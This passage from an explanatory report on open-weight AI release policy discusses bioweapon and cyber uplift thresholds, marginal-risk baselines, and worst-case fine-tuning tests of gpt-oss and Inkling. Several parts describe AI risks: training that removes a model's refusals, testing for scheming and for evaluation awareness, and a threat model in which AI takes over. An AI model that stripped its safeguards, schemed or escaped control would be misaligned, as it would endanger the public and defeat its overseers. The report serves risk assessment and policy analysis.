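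None of these studies shows how likely an attack is. The Amazon participants never carried out their plans, and Hong and colleagues left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, but it gives a developer some idea of how a trial result might relate to the risk of an outbreak.

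Timing is a bigger problem for basing release decisions on such trials. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, but the results appeared in February 2026, when the companies already had newer models. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that in-depth studies often do not fit commercial release schedules. In practice, developers therefore act on weaker evidence and treat a threshold as crossed when they can no longer rule it out. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic was already unable to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons. The developer of a closed model can respond to such doubt with extra filters and monitoring, but an open developer who applied the same caution consistently might have to withhold a model that later proved harmless.

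### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered what would happen if developers published models above this kind of threshold anyway. Anthropic had recently said that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Greenblatt thought other companies probably had similar models or soon would have them.

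He estimated that open-weight models at this level would cause around 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. This is an average over possible outcomes, with few deaths in most years and millions in a very bad one. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1% a year.

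With an added chance of exactly 0.1%, the calculation gives 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be roughly 0.3%, or the calculation would have to assign some probability to pandemics worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists exist. Well-publicised early attacks could also inspire imitators.

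He then weighs this harm against the ordinary benefits of openness. If each life is worth $1 million to $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for it, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1%, and he doubts that it would. Considering only these costs and benefits, he thinks release does more harm than good.

Greenblatt changes his mind because of the risk of AI takeover, in which extremely powerful AI systems escape human control and take power from people. He puts this risk at roughly 30%. He thinks open weights reduce it by letting researchers outside the big companies study and retrain the models, and by giving the public a better idea of what AI can do. Openness also helps outsiders build more capable systems, which he thinks is probably bad, but he expects the overall benefit to outweigh the deaths from weapons.

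With about 8 billion people alive, 100,000 expected deaths from bioterrorism are equivalent to a 1-in-80,000 chance of everyone dying. Someone who thinks takeover is anywhere near as likely as Greenblatt does needs only a tiny reduction in takeover risk to justify a year of open release. His conclusion would hold even if his bioterrorism estimate were off by a factor of ten, but not if openness fails to lower the risk of takeover.

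Greenblatt's argument is most vulnerable on the benefit to safety research. One critic replied that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that remains true, developers could keep dangerous large models closed, publish smaller ones, and preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt acknowledges that giving safety researchers better access to closed models would also weaken the case for release.

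He thinks releasing such models is probably good on balance, but he does not campaign for it because the loss of life would be large and the benefit is uncertain. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against release, because he thinks they would be opposing something that probably helps with their main concern and starting a damaging fight with supporters of open weights. He does favour pressing companies to keep their promises, and he wants developers of such open models to test them seriously, filter virology out of the training data and support better screening of DNA orders.

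Greenblatt still sets a capability limit, but for different capabilities. He thinks open release probably becomes harmful once models can greatly accelerate AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep operating without human help. Someone who followed his reasoning could accept releasing a model that reaches both thresholds in the table above, but object to releasing a later model because it could greatly accelerate AI research.

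### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander also advises against a campaign to restrict open weights, for a different reason. He doubts that openness can last, but in Astral Codex Ten he says he would wait for a first small attack to prompt restrictions. He points to the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as cases where people resisted preparing for a threat, then demanded action when it arrived.

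His example is an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one because the attacker had AI's help. He expects even that to cause a panic and a ban. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, leaving no small disaster to learn from.

Alexander acknowledges that AI may advance too quickly for any warning to come in time. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm governments even if no biological attack came first.

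The trials partly support the objection. Within about a year, models stopped making several of the laboratory mistakes they made in 2025, and no repeat of the trial has measured how this affects novices. Real attacks are much rarer than experiments. Anthrax is also a poor guide to the danger that accounts for most of Greenblatt's estimate. It doesn't normally spread between people, so a more effective attack can kill two people instead of one, whereas the first successful attack with a contagious agent could be the catastrophe.

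People also have to be able to recognise a warning. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five worrying cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research. Anthropic could find and block this use, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done. After a small attack, investigators might not know that AI had helped, let alone which model. Waiting for warnings is more reasonable if somebody is looking for them, for example through disease surveillance and by screening DNA orders.

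### Why cyber ability is harder to draw a line through

Alexander is less worried about hacking because people can recover from it, but a threshold is harder to write for cyber. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level.

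Unlike the biological thresholds, this one does not refer to a person receiving help. A person has to handle the cells and materials in a biological attack, but a model connected to a computer can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. This makes testing easier in one respect, because developers can run the model against copies of real systems and see whether it breaks in, without recruiting volunteers for eight weeks.

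A model's success at finding and exploiting software flaws is harder to interpret, because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. Maintainers need to find a program's flaws to secure it, and often need a working attack to show that a flaw is real and that the repair has fixed it. Biology has some of this overlap too, since vaccine researchers need to understand pathogens. But most users never ask a model for advanced virology, so a developer can remove much of it with little effect on them. Removing the ability to find faults in software would make a model worse at programming, one of the main things people use it for.

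Specifying the attacker more precisely doesn't solve this. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, set a threshold that applies if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure using the model. That is much clearer than "low-skilled actor", but whether a model meets the threshold still depends on how well the infrastructure is defended. If operators repair their systems, the same model can fall back below the threshold.

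Openness could also affect whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them, and that AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to fully trust in the systems most likely to be attacked. Early polling of experts suggested that attackers would have the advantage, at least at first. But a ban on publishing any model that can find serious flaws would deprive defenders who need to run such a model privately, as Hugging Face did.

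The biological thresholds come closer to describing abilities that few people should ever have. A cyber threshold depends much more on when the model is released. A model that finds software flaws could cause enormous damage if its developer published it before software companies had used it, but much less six months later if those companies had fixed the flaws and customers had installed the updates.

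## Limits set by marginal risk: what a release adds to what already exists

A model that finds software flaws can do the most damage while attackers have nothing comparable. Many supporters of open weights therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what is already available. Buytaert's condition for blocking a release is based on marginal risk. Reflection AI published Beam after concluding that the model added no material risk compared with what people could already download.

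Judging a model by its marginal risk is hard to fault for a single decision. It becomes a problem when many developers do it in turn, because each release can raise the existing level of danger that the next developer compares its own model against.

### Judging one release in six steps

The best-known method for assessing marginal risk comes from Kapoor and 24 co-authors. Most were academics, but a few worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models. They adapted threat modelling, the computer-security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They thought people in the debate were talking past each other. One researcher would show that an open model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another would reply that the same information was on the internet.

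Their method has six steps. One of their own examples concerns attackers who use AI to search software for flaws:

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and how. In this example, the attackers range from lone hackers to groups that work for a state.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.
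3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. They also build systems in layers, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and some companies pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether those tools relied on open models.
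5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to help a popular fuzzer test more of a program's code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

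Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also cautioned that a closed release is not automatically safer. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, but it may not recognise an attacker, because looking for software flaws is often legitimate work.

The conclusion is outdated. By October 2026 Epoch AI had shown that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks, so anyone repeating the fourth step would now find evidence that did not exist in 2024. The sixth step makes the analysis easy to update, because a reader can see which assumptions to check again.

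The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, and victims had already come forward. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. They thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, and favoured acting against models made specifically for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

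They then scored seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the studies, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence that open models added risk.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it does not show by itself that open models have made society less safe. It also does not show that they haven't. Whether missing evidence counts in favour of release depends on who has to prove their case, and the six steps do not settle that. In 2026 Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones, and Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still fail to make this comparison systematically.

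Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it covers only known dangers. It also does not solve coordination problems, since it assesses one release at a time.

### From a research method to US policy

The US government adopted much the same approach in July 2024. An executive order from President Biden had required the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) produced *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency assessed the risks specific to open weights, not those of AI in general. It concluded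 that the government should not restrict open weights.

In a fact sheet released with the report, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government actively monitor for risks but refrain from restricting the models then available. Officials would first collect evidence, for example by supporting safety research and, where appropriate, compelling audits of powerful models, whether open or closed. They would then evaluate the evidence and, if necessary, act on it. Possible actions included restricting access to models.

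This amounts to a stated limit for a government, though it has no numerical threshold. It is also more cautious than the July 2026 open letter, whose signatories asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Under NTIA's approach, officials could act on a worrying evaluation before anyone had used the model to hurt people.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the government continued to test open models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, now does this work, with more emphasis on competition with China. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Trump's AI Action Plan and called the evaluation a groundbreaking one of "American vs. adversary AI", as NIST reported. CAISI compared the models' cost and popularity as well as their security. It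 has since assessed several more Chinese open models.

There has been less progress on deciding when to act. CAISI's published assessment of Kimi K3, carried out with AISI, includes measurements but no view on whether Moonshot should publish the weights, and no level of ability that would lead to a restriction. The assessment came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. It could warn defenders, but US officials had little power to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model. They could try to keep Americans from using the model, but that would not stop attackers elsewhere. NTIA's plan for monitoring followed by restriction works best for models built in the United States, and the strongest open models now come from abroad.

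### How small steps add up

The main objection to a marginal-risk limit is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose someone using the best model available for download has a 10% chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Each new release raises that chance by 2 percentage points, and every developer is willing to publish a model that adds no more than 3.

| Releases so far | Chance of success | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
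| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | – | – |
| 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 30% | 2 points | 20 points |

After ten releases the chance of success has tripled, from 10% to 30%, and no developer has broken the rule. A single release that caused the same increase would have exceeded the limit almost seven times over, even though the resulting danger to the public would be the same.

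Every developer in this example can run honest tests, publish the results and correctly report that its model made little difference. If developers used their full allowance of 3 points every time, the chance would reach 40%.

In practice the steps can be too small to detect. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% at the usual level of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. A developer who runs a small trial may therefore report "no significant increase" even if there was a real one. In effect, the developer then tolerates any increase the trial can't detect, which could be much more than 3 points.

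Open models from China have advanced in such steps, though the steps have varied in size. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. By June 2026, according to CAISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Kimi K3 followed a month later.

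### How Kimi K3 moved the baseline

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, AISI and CAISI tested the model and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their two main tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model details of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards credit for each stage the model reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network in which a complete break-in requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

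Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open model for cyberattacks. The security company Irregular also tested Kimi K3 on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete one of these attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
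| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Any challenge solved on CyScenarioBench | No | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help, once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. The simulation was easier than a real network in some ways. It had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure a route through it existed.

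Whether Kimi K3 added risk depends on which models it is compared with. It was clearly more capable than other open models but well behind the best closed ones, so a developer could argue that publishing it gave the world no new ability. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while the public versions keep them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it might have been the best model available to an attacker blocked by the closed providers.

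TechInformed reported that Moonshot then published the weights. After that, a developer whose model could complete a simulated break-in one time in ten could reasonably say that releasing it added nothing to the break-in capability already available.

Reflection used the new baseline in November. Its safety framework rates a model's risk as Limited if the model does not materially expand the threat landscape "relative to comparable open-weight models". Beam received that rating in all four categories. Kimi K3 was one of the twelve models in the comparison, and it often scored higher than Beam. On a test of redesigning DNA sequences to evade DNA suppliers' screening, Kimi K3 led with 46% and Beam scored 28%. No single model sets the baseline on every test. GLM-5.2 led on practical virology questions, where Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3.

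Reflection also ran a small trial with Kimi K3 as the control. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Most participants in both groups scored zero.

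Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros give this some support, but nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. If Kimi K3 had been very helpful, Beam could have been almost as helpful and still have compared well. The trial used a moving baseline because it compared Beam with the latest rival instead of with people working without AI.

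### When the same model would have arrived anyway

Timing affects marginal risk too. Suppose a published model causes 120 units of harm a year. If another developer would have published an equal model three months later, the release adds three months of harm, or 30 units. If no one else would have published one for two years, it adds 240 units.

The model and the damage it does each year are the same in both cases. The only difference is what others would have done, which the developer has to guess. A developer who wants to publish has an obvious motive to believe that a rival is about to do the same, and outsiders will find it hard to show otherwise.

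Measurements of the gap between open and closed models help a little. A leading company that published its best model would have been answerable for 40 to 70 units at the cyber gap of four to seven months that AISI estimated in July 2026, compared with 60 to 100 at the 2025 gap of six to ten months. So a shrinking gap makes each release easier to excuse, even if models are becoming more dangerous. AISI also warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026.

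This way of counting can also miss harm entirely. Suppose two developers publish equivalent models on the same day. Each can truthfully say that if it had withheld its model, the other's would have done the same damage. The method therefore attributes no harm to either developer, even though together they added 120 units a year. An agreement to withhold both models would have prevented that harm, so the moving baseline creates a bargaining problem as well as a measurement problem.

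In the calculation, harm is the same every year. For dangers that decline quickly, such as software flaws that defenders are already fixing, the 30 units are best read as a rough minimum.

### Safety frameworks that bend when a rival releases

Some companies have written the moving baseline into their safety frameworks, as OpenAI did in April 2025. If another developer releases a model at one of OpenAI's two danger levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

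Under its own conditions, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that relaxing its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

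The requirement to stay more protective than the rival does restrain companies, because two that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But it lets everyone lower their protections to just above those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk protects less than it seems to, because each change in a series can fall short of a "meaningful" increase, as each of the ten releases did.

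A developer of open models would find OpenAI's conditions very hard to meet. If the rival has published weights that anyone can strip of safeguards, another set of open weights is hardly more protective, unless its developer has removed the dangerous knowledge from the training data. A company could use the clause to loosen the filters on a closed model, but the clause does little to justify responding to a rival's open release with another.

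Anthropic reached a similar position in a different way. It later described its original 2023 policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

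However, Anthropic says in the policy that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Rivals' conduct mostly determines when Anthropic must do more. The company promises to keep to the stricter industry-wide standards in situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

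The change was smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed Anthropic's candour because honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

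OpenAI and Anthropic at least have to announce such a change. A developer whose limit refers only to marginal risk doesn't need a special clause, because its limit loosens automatically. Under Reflection's definition, a model poses a Critical cyber risk only if it makes a decisive contribution to a severe attack or to a broad shift in favour of attackers, and if that contribution was impossible with "a released open model or a frontier model without robust mitigations". A closed competitor that neglects its safeguards can therefore raise Reflection's limit without publishing any weights, even if no one at Reflection decides to relax it.

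### Fixing the date

The simplest remedy is to choose a baseline and keep it, as OpenAI does with its 2021 baseline for known biological and chemical weapons. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the example of the ten releases, a fixed baseline of 10% with a tolerance of 3 points would rule out any model that raised the chance of success above 13%. The second release, at 14%, would be the first to exceed that limit.

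Testing against a fixed date is also practical. Researchers can approximate the conditions of 2021 by giving a control group the internet without AI, as Hong and colleagues did. The result gives some indication of AI's total effect, and testers can compare it with results from earlier years.

A fixed date works poorly when other developers ignore it. Suppose their releases have already raised attackers' chance of success to 30%. A developer whose model gives attackers a 20% chance would still have to withhold it, although any attacker could download something better. The public would lose a useful model and gain almost no protection.

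This problem is much worse for open developers than for the closed companies that wrote these baselines, because a closed company can add safeguards to a model that exceeds the limit and keep selling it. A strict baseline therefore restricts OpenAI less than it would restrict Reflection, which probably helps explain why open developers prefer to compare themselves with one another.

### Capping the total

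Another remedy is to limit the combined effect of all releases. If developers agreed that no open model should raise the chance of success above 20%, the first five releases in the example could go ahead and the sixth could not. Unlike the total of separate allowances for each developer, this cap would not grow when new companies enter the market.

A cap on cumulative risk would require someone to track the total. Developers would need a common test, a shared estimate of the current total, and a way to settle disputes when one laboratory measured a model at 19% and another at 21%. A government institute such as CAISI or AISI could do this, since both already compare models from different companies on the same tests. But a cap might also encourage companies to rush to publish, because those that released early would use up the allowance, leaving none for later ones.

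A cap also fails if an outsider breaks it, just as a fixed date does. Once a model above 20% is available, the countries and companies that accepted the cap have to decide whether to keep withholding weaker models. *Beyond the Binary* avoids this calculation by asking developers to show that a model is safe to release. That standard is stricter, but a developer might never be able to meet it for a very capable model.

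### Does withholding a copy protect anyone?

Defenders of marginal risk reply that all these remedies punish the wrong developer. If the danger is already public, a company that withholds an equal model protects nobody, while its users lose the benefits of competition and of running the model themselves. On this view, the moving baseline reflects current conditions, and a developer who still uses the 2021 baseline is relying on outdated facts.

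This is right about close substitutes, and it is the main reason not to rely on a fixed date alone. But two models with similar test scores may not be close substitutes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and uses 104 billion at a time. Beam has about 501 billion and uses about 23 billion, so it is much cheaper to run. A somewhat weaker model that runs on cheaper hardware could be used by attackers who can't afford to run the stronger one. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* allows for this. The company released its Inkling models partly on the grounds that equal or stronger ones could already be downloaded, but it called such a finding "important but not sufficient" and also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

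Comparisons made at release can also miss later changes. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example because its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can bypass its safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. A model that looks equivalent to its rivals at release could later become more dangerous if it responds better to further training.

The reply also applies only to developers who follow. The first developer to publish a model with a given ability can't argue that a comparable one is already available. By Raschka's measurements in December 2026, the best American open model was about twelve weeks behind the best Chinese one. A marginal-risk limit therefore restricts most American developers very little at present, since their models rarely exceed what Moonshot or Z.ai has already published. It would greatly restrict the leader, whose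 decision to release a model changes the baseline for everyone else.

A developer could test each model against both a fixed baseline and the best open models of the day, and publish both results. If the model crossed a danger level on the fixed baseline, the developer would withhold it unless an equally dangerous model that was just as cheap and easy to use was already available. Developers behind the leader could still release models that match existing ones, but they would have to disclose how dangerous those models were. The leader could no longer justify a large total increase in danger over the baseline by pointing out that its latest model added only a little.

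## How developers test whether an open model has reached a limit

Whichever baseline a developer chooses, it also has to measure what its own model could do. An open model may refuse every question about pathogens on the day of release and answer them a week later, after someone has trained the refusals away, so testing only the released version can understate the danger. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer's own testers try to find this out before release by training the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, then testing that version.

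Few developers have reported testing whether an open model has reached a limit. Casper and colleagues read the technical report for the most downloaded model of 2025 from each of ten leading developers of open language models. Only OpenAI reported such tests, for gpt-oss. The others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, may have run some without publishing them.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

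OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, the larger with 117 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the larger one. The paper notes that developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests, a method that tests only the released version.

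The researchers first described an attacker, a person or group with the technical skill to collect training material on dangerous subjects and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then played the attacker's part using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which is better than what most real attackers would have. The system rewards a model for good answers and adjusts its weights accordingly.

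The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. They did not do the same for self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below that threshold.

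The limit was OpenAI's High level, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. Written tests can't measure that directly, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the public version.

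OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to find out whether it would add to the dangers of existing open models. The table combines the models' biology results with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against other open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Better | No clear difference |
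| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in experts' own unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

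The hacking version improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. It still scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. None of the models completed any of five simulated network break-ins unaided. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked knowledge of security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

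### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the fine-tuning. The company also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent. One change was the test on unpublished procedures, which the company added because published ones might have been in a model's training data.

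That test, the closest to practical laboratory experience, gave the study's least reassuring result, because gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on it even before the extra biology training. Wallace and colleagues still judged that gpt-oss added little biological risk overall, since on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version. Their comparison also made gpt-oss look worse in one way, because they did not fine-tune the other models, whose worst-case capabilities must be higher than their scores.

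The open models that served as a baseline for gpt-oss changed during testing. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI ran its own comparison and concluded that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for release within weeks, although gpt-oss had not changed. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

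The comparison with o3 is a sensible shortcut, but it relies on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. OpenAI placed o3 below High despite its strong results in virology, and outsiders have limited means of checking that judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared companies' reports with the STREAM reporting standard. For one of o3's biology tests, OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, some only partly.

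The margin for error was also small in biology. OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss. The margin was wider in cybersecurity, because the company considered even its best released models well below the threshold.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines asked much the same question about its Inkling models but used a milder form of the test. It released Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, would follow after testing, and the company published them on 30 July.

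The company's internal tests had three parts. The first covered weapons and hacking, and checked whether the models could both recite their knowledge and apply it in realistic settings. The second covered other kinds of misuse, including tasks in which the model uses tools. The third paired harmful requests with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages. These requests came as text, images and audio, because a model may refuse a typed request but answer the same request when someone speaks it.

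Four outside organisations also had access before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules on misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable people, such as users at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. Thinking Machines reports that none of the four found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

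Finally, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The variants gave no new help and remained comparable to other open models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This last test covers less than OpenAI's did. Thinking Machines describes training the variants to comply, which reveals what a model already knows, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. An attacker with money and expertise could do both. In OpenAI's study, the biology version improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it learned to do more, so a test that only removes refusals can underestimate the worst case.

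Readers also have to take more of the result on trust. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists dozens of scores for programming, reasoning and vision, but none for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. Its safety scores mainly measure how well the model's refusals work. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try to trick it. That score is useful to a company building a chatbot, but an attacker would use a version with the refusals removed. The card also advises businesses to add separate filters, which an attacker can leave out.

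The conclusion is still plausible, at least for hacking. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical command-line work. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, which people could already download, scored 71.3% and 82.7%. A model that trails this far in general computer work is unlikely to be the best open model for cyberattacks. No similar figures are available for biology.

Inkling-Small deserved a separate assessment because it is easier to run. Its compressed version needs one high-end chip where Inkling needs four, yet it scored higher than Inkling on one standard programming test, 80.2% to 77.6%. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports the same finding of no material risk. Public scores again offer some support for that finding, since DeepSeek's V4 Flash, an open model of about the same size, scored 79.0% on the same test.

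### What tests before release leave out

Testers can only use the tools, data and training methods that exist when they run the test, but an attacker can download the model and wait for better ones.

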